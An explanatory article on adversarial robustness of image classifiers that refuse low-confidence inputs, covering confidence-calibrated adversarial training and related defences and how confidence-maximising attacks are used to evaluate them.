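# Do adversarial defences that rely on low confidence survive attacks that maximise confidence?

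## What is a defence that relies on low confidence?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. If the classifier is a neural network, an attacker can often make it give the wrong class by changing the input so slightly that a person sees no difference. An input changed in this way, within some stated limit, is an adversarial example. Most defences are meant to make the classifier give the right class despite the change. A defence that relies on low confidence is meant to make the classifier's confidence low on adversarial examples, and the classifier gives no answer when its confidence falls below a set level. The defence can therefore work without recovering the right class, as long as the wrong class gets a low score. Whether it does may depend on what the attacker was trying to achieve.

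### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any numbers, including negative ones. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. For class k with logit zₖ,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Confidence here means a network's largest class probability, as in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020). Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and ship, gives a photograph of a cat the logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for ship, so the network answers "cat" with confidence 0.84. The paper's method, CCAT, trains a network to give near-uniform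 probabilities on adversarial examples, so that its confidence on them is close to the lowest possible value, which is one third with three classes and 0.1 with ten.

This arithmetic does not make 0.84 a reliable estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Softmax divides all of the probability among the listed classes, even when the picture shows none of them. Networks of a very common type can be highly confident about inputs unlike anything they were trained on (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, 2018). Confidence is computed from the pixels, so an attacker who controls the pixels has some control over the confidence. Carlini and Wagner (2017) remarked in passing, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, that an adversary can easily control it. They were referring to ordinary networks, whereas a defence that relies on low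 confidence is meant to make that control difficult.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little unless its author states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats this statement, called the threat model, as an integral part of the defence. The attacker may aim for any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack).

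The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest alteration to any single value in the image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared alterations. If an attacker alters three values by 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02, the L∞ norm of the change is 0.03 and the L2 norm is about 0.037.

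The choice of norm matters more than this small case suggests. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 values, which researchers scale to run from 0 to 1. A common L∞ budget is 0.03, roughly eight of the 256 brightness levels. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 norm of about 1.7. An L2 budget of 2 would allow that change, and would also allow an attacker to switch four values all the way from 0 to 1, which would exceed the L∞ budget. A network that withstands every change within the L∞ budget may therefore fail under the L2 budget.

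A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters and can compute with them freely. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which may be only the class or may include the probabilities, and the number of queries may be limited. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. For a defence with a confidence threshold, this means assuming that the attacker also knows the threshold.

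With the threat model fixed, one can count failures. Standard robust error is the share of test inputs for which some allowed perturbation prevents a correct answer. For N test images xₙ with true classes yₙ, and with f(x) standing for the class that the network outputs,

robust error = (1/N) Σₙ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ]

The bracket equals 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, and the maximum is its value under the worst allowed change δ. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 unaltered images, and for each of another 350, some allowed change would make its answer wrong. The standard robust error is then 45%, which includes the first 100 images because leaving an image unaltered is one of the allowed changes.

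Nobody can try every allowed change to an image of 3,072 values, so evaluators run attacks and count the successes. The measured robust error is therefore a lower bound on the true one, and a better attack can only raise it. The formula also does not account for refusals to answer, so defences that refuse need a separate error measure.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows.

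1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of a chosen loss with respect to the image. For each value it gives the direction that makes the loss grow.
3. Move every value by a small step α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the budget: where a value has moved by more than ε, cut the change back to ε.
5. Repeat the last three steps, from tens to thousands of times, and if necessary begin again from other starting points.

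In symbols, one round is x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))). The attacker chooses the loss L. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a suitable loss the key component of an attack built for a particular defence. The usual starting point is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. For the cat photograph it is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. Increasing this loss lowers the probability of "cat".

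PGD also serves the defender. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem over the network's weights w:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the most harmful change to each image. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimise the average harm (E) from these changes over the data. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images and updates the weights on the results, each labelled with its correct class.

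Their CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of only 46% against the strongest attacks they tried. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, broke six completely and one partly, and could not invalidate the claims for adversarial training. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images in the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, where a CIFAR-10 network trained only on adversarial examples misclassified 19.4% of unaltered test images, against 8.3% for a normally trained one.

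Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust measurements made with PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But those experiments used cross-entropy loss, and did not examine how well PGD maximises confidence in a wrong class on a network trained to keep that confidence low.

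### Refusing to answer

A classifier with confidence thresholding accepts an input and gives its answer only if its confidence is at least τ, a threshold the designer picks. Otherwise, it rejects the input. The table applies a threshold of 0.6 to the cat photograph and two altered versions of it.

| Input | Cat | Dog | Ship | Answer without a threshold | Outcome at τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
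| Original photograph | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | cat, right | accepted, right |
| Altered, unsure | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 | dog, wrong | rejected |
| Altered, confident | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | dog, wrong | accepted, wrong |

Standard robust error counts the two altered pictures equally as errors, because the answer is "dog" both times. With the threshold in place, the error at 0.45 confidence never reaches the user, and it is harmless as long as the system handles refused inputs sensibly, such as by passing them to a person. The error at 0.90 still reaches the user, as it would with no defence.

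A designer could also stop the confident error by raising τ to 0.95, but the classifier would then reject the original photograph, which it classified correctly with a confidence of 0.84. Stutz and colleagues set τ so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the clean images it gets right. For CCAT on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, this put τ at about 0.6. Because the threshold alone is not enough, training must keep the confidence of wrong answers below a level that nearly all right answers exceed.

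Defences rejected low-confidence inputs before CCAT. *SafetyNet* (2017) combined a separate detector of adversarial inputs with a rule that rejected inputs classified with low confidence. Rejection by confidence is still in use. *JevBreak* (2026) reports that a confidence threshold of 0.85 worked as intended on four of the seven systems tested and failed on two.

### Low confidence under which attack?

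The experiments in *SafetyNet* seemed to support the rule, because attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector produced adversarial examples with low confidence. This may mean that no confident errors exist within the budget, or that they exist but the attack was not designed to find them. A cross-entropy attack on the cat photograph tries to lower the probability of "cat". Its loss is the same whether that probability moves to "dog" or is split between "dog" and "ship", but a classifier with a threshold is more likely to reject the image if it is split. Low confidence under such an attack may therefore be weak evidence that these defences would survive an attack that seeks high confidence, and their value depends on whether they would.

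When the early defences appeared, it was already clear that attackers could aim for high confidence. The attack that Carlini and Wagner used has a setting, κ, for how far the logit of the wrong class should exceed the next highest. At κ = 0 the attack stops when the wrong class is barely ahead, which produces what they call low-confidence adversarial examples. Larger values produce high-confidence ones. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a software library for attacks, says that an attacker prefers the more confident of two possible adversarial examples, and that an attacker who knows the confidence threshold should spend computing time on the errors that have not yet passed it.

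*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* gives an early example of low confidence that vanished under optimisation. It compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with two modified ones, CEDA and ACET, which were both much less confident on plain noise. On noise optimised as an attack, CEDA failed as completely as the ordinary network, and only ACET did better. The images were noise rather than altered photographs, so the case is only an analogy, though a close one.

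An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Athalye and colleagues add that the attack must be designed after the defence is completely specified, and that only the threat model may restrict the attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without an adaptive attack to be of very limited use, because all existing attacks were shaped by earlier defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

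In 2017, Grosse and colleagues built a detector by retraining a network with an extra class reserved for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples they generated against the original, undefended network. They then ran the same attack directly on the defended network, with an ordinary digit class as the target. It succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

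High confidence alone is sometimes enough to get an adversarial example past a detector. Athalye and colleagues studied a detector that examines how an input's internal representation relates to neighbouring ones. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples without accounting for the detector, which classified 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen they selected from recent conferences. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how it should change for the new one. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still find robustness tests inconsistent and unreliable, partly because of unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets.

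## How is a classifier trained to be unsure about adversarial inputs?

Ordinary training does not make a network unsure about adversarial examples. CCAT does, by changing the training labels. Stutz and colleagues label most altered images with nearly equal probabilities for all classes, whereas adversarial training gives the correct class a probability of 1 for every altered image.

### One training step

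Each step of CCAT training runs as follows.

1. Draw 100 training images at random and leave half of them unaltered.
2. For each image in the other half, run PGD for 40 rounds to find the change δ, within the L∞ budget, that gives some wrong class the highest probability.
3. Compute a weight λ between 0 and 1 from the size of δ.
4. Mix the true label with the uniform distribution, in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, to get a target for the altered image.
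5. Update the network on both halves, using the true labels for the unaltered images and the mixed targets for the altered ones.

The weight and the target are

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

t = λ · one-hot(y) + (1 − λ) · 1/K

Here K is the number of classes, and one-hot(y) gives 1 to the true class and 0 to every other. The exponent ρ sets how fast the weight on the true label falls as the change grows. The loss on an altered image is the cross-entropy with the target t, −Σₖ tₖ ln pₖ, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal t.

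The attack in the second step raises the probability of a wrong class, whereas standard adversarial training uses an attack that lowers the probability of the true class. It starts either from the original image or from a random point whose distance from the image is drawn uniformly between 0 and ε. Sampling uniformly from the whole L∞ ball would put almost every starting point near its edge, because at least one of the image's 3,072 values would almost certainly change by nearly ε. Since λ depends on the distance, drawing the distance uniformly probably helps the network learn the intermediate targets.

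The unaltered half of the training images keeps the network useful, because a network trained only on heavily altered images could reach a low loss by giving uniform probabilities to every input. The code that Stutz and colleagues published turns adversarial training into CCAT with a new attack objective, a loss that accepts mixed targets and the function for λ.

### Targets with ten classes

The table below gives the targets for ten classes and ρ = 10, the value used in the paper's main experiments. The last column shows the true-class target under a linear fade (ρ = 1).

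| Size of change ÷ ε | λ | True class | Each wrong class | True class if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For example, when a change to the image uses one tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The true class gets this 0.35 plus a tenth of the remaining 0.65, for a target of 0.41. The target falls very steeply. With a budget of 0.03, changing the image by one brightness level out of 256 uses 13% of the budget and lowers the true-class target to 0.32.

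Stutz and colleagues tried exponents ρ from 1 to 12. On CIFAR-10, under a confidence-maximising attack, the error rate among inputs that could pass the threshold fell from 72.4% at ρ = 1 to 63.0% at ρ = 10. On SVHN it fluctuated between 33% and 44% and was lowest at ρ = 6, so the evidence for a high exponent is weaker there. They kept ρ = 10 because it did better against attacks not used in training.

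To test whether the new attack alone would be enough, they also trained a network on confidence-maximising attacks with the true labels as targets. Its error rate past the threshold was 52.5% on SVHN and 61.5% on CIFAR-10, close to the 54.9% and 60.9% of ordinary adversarial training. Any advantage CCAT has must therefore come mainly from its targets.

These targets never rank a wrong class first, but at the edge of the budget they give the right class no advantage. Training therefore does little to teach the network to classify altered images correctly, and CCAT has almost no robustness without the threshold. When it was removed, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 95% of test images under attack.

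### Why low confidence might extend to unseen attacks

The formula for λ assigns a uniform target to any change larger than ε, but training never includes such changes. The network therefore has to extrapolate beyond ε, and Stutz and colleagues argue that low confidence extrapolates better than high confidence.

On the straight line from a handwritten 2 to a handwritten 7, adversarial training teaches the network to answer "2" confidently near one end and "7" confidently near the other, but it doesn't cover the middle. If the network extends both confident answers inwards, it must switch abruptly between them, and an attacker who can push a 2 past the switch gets a confident error. Predicting uniform probabilities in the middle avoids the abrupt switch without contradicting either label. The steep fade is meant to help with this, because it makes the output almost uniform well before the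 edge of the budget, and the loss doesn't reward the network for departing from uniform probabilities beyond that edge. The same reasoning should cover other norms, since an L2 attack that changes a few pixels a great deal lands outside the L∞ budget.

The CCAT paper presents its diagnosis of adversarial training as a hypothesis and supports it mostly with plots. When a 2 from MNIST was gradually blended into a 7, the CCAT network's probabilities quickly became uniform, while the adversarially trained network stayed confident even on blends that resemble no digit. The pattern was similar along the directions that an attack had found for some test images from SVHN and CIFAR-10. But a plot along one line cannot rule out confident errors along others, and an attacker can choose which line to follow. Attacks that start from random noise are a harder test because they can seek high confidence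 in any class. The CCAT networks rejected all the resulting inputs on all three datasets, although their training had included none.

### Two points on a line

Stutz and colleagues also claim that CCAT reduces accuracy less than adversarial training does, and they prove it for a problem with only two inputs. The input x = 0 belongs to class 2 and has probability p₀, while x = ε belongs to class 1 and has probability 1 − p₀. A classifier can get both right, so the lowest possible error is zero. But the two inputs are ε apart, so an attacker can turn either into the other.

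Let p₀ be 0.3. Write a for the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2 at x = 0, and b for the same difference at x = ε. Adversarial training takes, for each input, the larger of the losses at the two points, which gives an expected loss of

0.3 · max{ln(1 + eᵃ), ln(1 + eᵇ)} + 0.7 · max{ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ), ln(1 + e⁻ᵇ)}

The larger of a and b determines the first maximum and the smaller determines the second, so moving them closer together lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when a = b = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The network then gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 at both points, so it predicts class 1 at both and misclassifies the 30% of inputs that belong to class 2. Training on half clean and half adversarial inputs has the same solution.

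Under CCAT, x = 0 appears in training both as a clean input with label 2, with weight 0.3, and as the adversarial version of the other input, with weight 0.7. The adversarial version has a uniform target because the change is as large as ε. The best probability for class 2 at x = 0 is therefore 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.65. At x = ε, class 1 gets 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.85. Both predictions are correct, so the clean error is zero. The proof requires only that λ at distance ε be smaller than both p₀/(1 − p₀) and its inverse, which here means below 0.43. If λ were 0.5 at that distance, class 2 would get only 0.475 at x = 0, and CCAT would also err on 30% of clean inputs.

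The example shows that hard labels on altered inputs can force a network to give up accuracy, and that softened labels can avoid this. It is less clear whether the same conflict explains the accuracy lost on photographs. At a budget of 0.03, the conflict would require images from different classes, such as a cat and a dog, that differ by no more than eight brightness levels at any pixel. CCAT's error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training with the same half-and-half batches, but the proposition does not establish why.

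The example also doesn't show any gain in robustness, although the paper presents it as a case where CCAT achieves both robustness and accuracy. The proof compares only clean errors. If an attacker moves x = 0 to x = ε, the CCAT network predicts class 1 with a confidence of 0.85, higher than its 0.65 confidence in the correct class at x = 0. Any threshold that accepts both clean inputs also accepts both attacks, so the error under attack is 100%. The adversarially trained network always predicts class 1, so its error stays at 30%. An input moved to x = ε could be considered a genuine member of class 1, but then the budget is too large for the problem, and no training method can fix that.

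### Equalising the wrong classes

CCAT needs an attack at every training step. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) tried to make adversarial examples easier to detect by training on clean images alone. Their loss, reverse cross-entropy, uses a label that gives 0 to the true class and an equal share to every other class, or one ninth each when there are ten classes. The network learns to give the true class the lowest probability and to spread the rest evenly over the other classes. At test time, they reverse the sign of all the logits before applying softmax, so the true class gets the highest probability.

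The indirect method is meant to make the wrong classes equally probable without lowering confidence in the right one. With ten classes, if the reversed network's output is within 0.001 of its target for every class, the paper's bounds put the final probability of the true class within 0.081 of 1 and the probabilities of the wrong classes within 0.00016 of one another.

Suppose a network of this kind gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for cat and 0.05 each for dog and ship. If the attacker must keep the two lower probabilities equal, cat loses its lead only when all three classes reach one third. If the attacker instead raises only dog, so that the probabilities become 0.45 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.05 for ship, the two lower probabilities are no longer equal, and a detector that measures their evenness can flag the image. An adversarial example that barely crosses the boundary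 therefore has either low confidence or unequal probabilities for the remaining classes.

The argument does not cover an attacker who goes further, to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, where the classifier is confident and the runners-up are equal again. Confident errors defeat a confidence threshold in Pang and colleagues' own results. They measured how well confidence separates clean images from adversarial ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. On CIFAR-10, the score was 99.6 against a standard attack by Carlini and Wagner. It fell to 0.2 when κ was raised to 10, which made the same attack produce confident errors. At that score, nearly every adversarial example had higher confidence than the clean images.

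The actual defence therefore thresholds the density of training images of the predicted class around the input in the network's last hidden layer. It scored 91.8 against the confident attack. When the attack also targeted this density, 88% of the resulting CIFAR-10 examples reached at least the median density of the training images. Training with reverse cross-entropy made the average change needed about three times as large as for a normally trained network, but its L2 norm was still only about 0.85.

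### Low confidence far from the data

CEDA and ACET, the networks trained for low confidence on noise, came from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, earlier work by Hein, one of CCAT's authors. The paper starts from the fact that a ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. An input that is scaled up far enough stays within a single piece, where the logits change in proportion to the distance. The gaps between the logits then normally grow without limit, and softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence approaching 1.

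No training removes this effect at arbitrary distances, but training can help within the fixed range of pixel values. CEDA adds noise images to the training data and penalises confidence on them. ACET first searches around each noise image for the point of highest confidence and penalises the confidence there. This search is similar to CCAT's but starts from noise, so it does not train the classifier to be unsure about small changes to real photographs. The effect also limits CCAT's extrapolation of uniform probabilities, which may extend across the range of pixel values but, in a ReLU network, will not normally continue indefinitely.

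### A class for abstaining

A classifier can also learn when to refuse without having to be unsure. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, added an "abstain" class to the network's outputs. On clean images, the network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, so abstaining there counts as an error. On adversarial examples, one version of their loss is

−ln(p_true + p_abstain)

which is low if either the true class or the abstain class has a high probability. If an altered cat gets 0.10 for "cat", 0.85 for "abstain" and 0.05 for "dog", the loss is 0.05, whereas cross-entropy with the true label would be 2.30. The network can thus learn to answer correctly on some altered images and to abstain on others, while CCAT prescribes the same fade for all. An attacker has to avoid the abstain class as well as the true one, so Laidlaw and Feizi designed six attacks that pursue both aims, used some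 of them in training and tested against all six.

They compared this method with a simpler one, which takes an adversarially trained classifier and abstains on every input within a chosen distance of a decision boundary. By their theorem for the simpler method, if a classifier has, for example, a clean error of 10% and a standard robust error of 45%, abstaining within the full distance ε of a boundary lowers accepted errors under attack to at most 10% but raises the combined rate of errors and refusals on clean images to 45%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network with the abstain class had fewer errors and refusals on clean images than this baseline, and fewer accepted errors under attack.

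### Low confidence on which inputs?

Lowering confidence on all inputs would achieve nothing, because the designer sets the threshold τ from the confidence of clean images, so τ would fall too. Label smoothing, a common training technique, mixes every training label with the uniform distribution in a fixed proportion, which lowers the target for clean images as well. Pang and colleagues rejected it for this reason. In CCAT, the proportion depends on δ, and a clean image keeps a target of 1.

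CCAT also teaches low confidence on some inputs that don't fool the network, because the weight λ depends only on the size of the change. An image that the attack moves to the edge of the budget gets a uniform target even if the network still classifies it correctly. The network might therefore refuse images with harmless noise of the same size. On CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and similar damage, CCAT's error rate was 8.5%, against 12.3% for a normally trained network, but that rate covers only accepted images and doesn't include how many the network refused.

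Extrapolating low confidence is also in tension with classifying new clean images. A new photograph usually lies much further than ε from every training image, so a network that gave uniform probabilities everywhere beyond the training budget would reject nearly all new photographs. To classify them, the network must become confident again across large regions that training never reached. The defence fails wherever an attacker can move an image into such a region where the network is confident in the wrong class.

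## What should an attacker maximise against such a defence?

PGD needs a quantity to increase, so an attacker who wants confident errors has to choose one. The choice follows from what counts as success. For an image x with true class y, a change δ within the budget succeeds if some wrong class k meets two conditions:

1. pₖ(x + δ) ≥ τ, so the classifier accepts the input.
2. pₖ(x + δ) is higher than the probability of any other class, so the classifier answers k.

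If τ is greater than 1/2, the first condition guarantees the second. The probabilities add up to 1, so a class with more than half of the total leaves less than half for all the others together. The attacker then only has to find out how high a wrong class can go:

m(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x + δ)

An accepted error exists within the budget exactly when m(x) ≥ τ. Since m(x) does not depend on the threshold τ, the attacker can run the search without knowing τ. Suppose m(x) is 0.97, 0.81, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.30 for five images. The attacker can get accepted errors on three images at τ = 0.6, two at τ = 0.7 and one at τ = 0.9. Hiding the threshold therefore gives the designer no protection, and knowing it only saves the attacker some computing time.

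### Thresholds of one half or less

With more than two classes, a designer could set τ below 1/2. This might be necessary to accept 99% of the right answers from a network that often has low confidence on clean photographs. Maximising the wrong-class probability is then not quite the right objective for an attacker.

An attacker facing a threshold of τ = 0.35 might make two altered versions of the cat photograph. The classifier gives the first a probability of 0.50 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.05 for ship, and the second 0.30 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.30 for ship. The first has the higher maximum wrong-class probability, 0.45 against 0.40, but the classifier still correctly labels it a cat. Only the second is an accepted error, because it is labelled a dog with a probability above τ.

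The remedy is to maximise confidence only over inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *New CleverHans Feature* lists both misclassification and higher confidence among an attacker's preferences. An attacker who puts misclassification first keeps the second picture here and the right candidate at any other threshold. When the threshold is above one half, the order of these preferences doesn't affect whether the attack succeeds.

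### Why a cross-entropy attack can miss

Maximising cross-entropy means minimising the probability of the true class. The table compares two outputs an attack might reach from the cat photograph, with τ = 0.6.

| Cat (true), dog, ship | Cross-entropy | Highest wrong-class probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 | 3.00 | 0.50 | rejected |
| 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.65 | accepted, wrong |

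An attack that maximises cross-entropy would fail because it would choose the first output, which has much higher cross-entropy than the second. If it maximised the wrong-class probability instead, it would choose the second output and succeed.

The size of the possible gap depends on the number of classes, K. If the true class has probability p, the other K − 1 classes share 1 − p, and the most probable of them has between (1 − p)/(K − 1) and 1 − p. With ten classes, an attack that pushes the true class to zero guarantees only that some wrong class has a probability of at least 0.11. With two classes, the single wrong class gets everything the true class loses, so the two objectives are the same and a two-class problem can't be used to compare them.

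A low probability for the true class is still necessary, since a wrong prediction accepted at 0.6 confidence leaves at most 0.4 for the true class. The cross-entropy attack keeps lowering the true class's probability long after meeting this condition, as its gradient with respect to the logits shows. At the first output in the table, where dog leads with 0.50, the two attacks push the logits as follows:

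| Logit | Cross-entropy attack | Attack that maximises ln p(dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| Dog | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Ship | +0.45 | −0.45 |

Both attacks push dog up equally hard. The cross-entropy attack also pushes ship up almost as much, and most of its push goes into lowering cat, which is already far behind. The other attack pushes ship down, which is necessary for dog to pass 0.6. An attacker changes pixels, not logits, so how far each push takes effect depends on the network, but the two attacks still have different aims.

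CCAT makes the difference larger. When all ten classes have a probability of 0.1, as its training encourages, the cross-entropy attack pushes the true class down with a strength of 0.9 and pushes the nine wrong classes up equally, each with a strength of 0.1. An attack on one chosen class pushes that class up with a strength of 0.9 and every other class down with a strength of 0.1. A cross-entropy attack may therefore easily cause wrong answers but leave the confidence near its minimum, which is the outcome the defence was trained for.

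The cross-entropy attack is still useful. It will also produce confident errors on a network where one wrong class gains most of the probability that the true class loses. Stutz and colleagues ran it alongside attacks that maximise confidence, pooled the results, and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. Adding a weaker attack to such a pool can raise the measured error but cannot lower it.

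### The margin in Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack, with its setting κ, comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), which introduced versions for three norms. The L2 version, aimed at a wrong class k, minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( max over j ≠ k of zⱼ − zₖ, −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second term falls as the logit of class k increases relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once it exceeds that logit by κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

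Carlini and Wagner originally proposed high-confidence adversarial examples to test transferability, meaning whether examples built on one network also fool another. They also applied their attacks to defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, and found that it provided little security benefit.

A lead in logits determines a probability only to within a range. If class k leads its nearest rival by exactly κ among K classes, its probability lies between 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ)), when all the rivals are tied, and just under 1/(1 + e^(−κ)), when all but one of the rivals have negligible probability. For ten classes, this gives the following ranges.

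| Lead κ | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

An attacker needs a lead of about 2.6 to be certain of passing τ = 0.6. At κ = 0, no error can have a confidence above one half, so a test at that setting provides very little evidence about a defence with a threshold. At κ = 10, every error has a confidence close to 1, which fits the collapse of the confidence score in Pang and colleagues' test at that setting.

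For margins below 2.6, the output with the larger margin can have the lower probability. Suppose dog has 0.62 and cat 0.38. Dog's margin is 0.49, and the classifier accepts the error. Now suppose dog has 0.40 and the other nine classes have 0.067 each. The margin rises to 1.79, but the classifier rejects the input. An attacker who maximised the margin would choose the second output. CCAT's training encourages near-uniform outputs of this kind, so such cases can plausibly arise.

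The attack also looks for the smallest change that reaches a given lead. Higher values of κ produce larger L2 distortion, according to the CleverHans library's documentation, CleverHans' *attacks module*. Under a fixed budget, the attacker gains nothing by making the change smaller. An attacker using κ would have to try several values to find one high enough to pass the threshold and low enough to stay within ε. Maximising the wrong-class probability within the budget makes that search unnecessary.

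### One search for each wrong class

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot designed the MaxConfidence attack for models with a confidence threshold. It runs an existing attack once for each wrong class, targeting that class. According to CleverHans, which includes an implementation, this procedure gives the optimal failure rate for every threshold above 0.5 if the underlying optimiser is optimal.

The limit of 0.5 was derived above, and the claim follows from the definition of m(x). An optimal base attack finds the highest probability that each wrong class can reach, and the largest of these is m(x). The condition about the optimiser is much harder to satisfy, because maximising a neural network's output over the pixels is generally a non-convex problem and PGD can stop short of the maximum. MaxConfidence therefore has the optimal objective, but no actual run is guaranteed to find m(x). If a run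 reaches only 0.55 on some image, an error at 0.65 may still exist.

Stutz and colleagues maximise m(x) with a single untargeted search, which at each step raises the probability of whichever wrong class is then the most probable. A perfect optimiser would find the same maximum if it searched separately for each wrong class, but an imperfect one might not. In the original cat photograph, dog has probability 0.11 and ship 0.04, so a single search begins by raising dog. Suppose dog can reach only 0.55 within the budget, while ship can reach 0.90. The single search may stop at 0.55, and the classifier then rejects the result, although a separate search for ship would have found the confident error.

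With ten classes, searching separately for each wrong class takes nine times as much computation as a single untargeted search. CCAT's training would need 360 rounds of PGD per altered image instead of 40, which is probably why Stutz and colleagues consider an untargeted attack suited to CCAT. The extra searches are more practical for an evaluator, who attacks a finished network once.

The objective doesn't depend on how the attacker may change the image. Stutz and colleagues used it for four norms and for adversarial frames, where the attacker may repaint only a border two or three pixels wide. The objective also doesn't need gradients. They used it in several black-box attacks, which estimate from the network's output probabilities whether a change has helped. An attacker who sees only an answer or a refusal doesn't have these probabilities, but can still tell which attempts the classifier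 accepted.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes the High Confidence Misclassification Outer Attack (HCMOA), which returns to separate searches and has two steps.

1. For each wrong class j, run PGD within the budget to maximise log pⱼ(x + δ).
2. Compare the results for all the wrong classes and keep the one with the highest log pⱼ.

"Outer" refers to the larger of two budgets in their evaluation. A separate "inner" attack looks for small changes that make the classifier refuse.

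Maximising log pⱼ is the same as minimising cross-entropy with j as the label, so the first step is an ordinary targeted attack, which many libraries include. A conventional evaluation can stop as soon as the predicted class changes, because any wrong answer counts as an error. If dog overtakes cat at 0.48 against 0.40, the attack could stop there, with an input that a confidence threshold of 0.6 would reject. HCMOA continues to the end of its search and chooses between classes by confidence.

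Chen and colleagues use the logarithm of every probability pⱼ that an attack is meant to raise. This doesn't change where the maximum is, because the logarithm increases whenever the probability does. The logarithm's gradient is the gradient of pⱼ divided by pⱼ, so it points in the same direction but is longer when pⱼ is small, by a factor of a thousand at pⱼ = 0.001. A version of PGD that uses only the signs of the current gradient would take the same step with or without the logarithm. The logarithm can help when pⱼ is so small that rounding turns the gradient of pⱼ into zero, and it changes how an attack with momentum weighs earlier gradients against later ones.

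Chen and colleagues describe HCMOA as stronger than the PGD attack in the CCAT paper. The two objectives have the same maximum, so any advantage must come from how HCMOA searches for it.

### When the classifier thresholds a different score

The derivation assumed that the classifier accepts or rejects an input by its softmax confidence. Other defences use other scores, so an attacker has to put the defence's actual acceptance rule into the objective. Chen and colleagues did this for each defence they compared, so that none would look robust only because the attack optimised the wrong objective.

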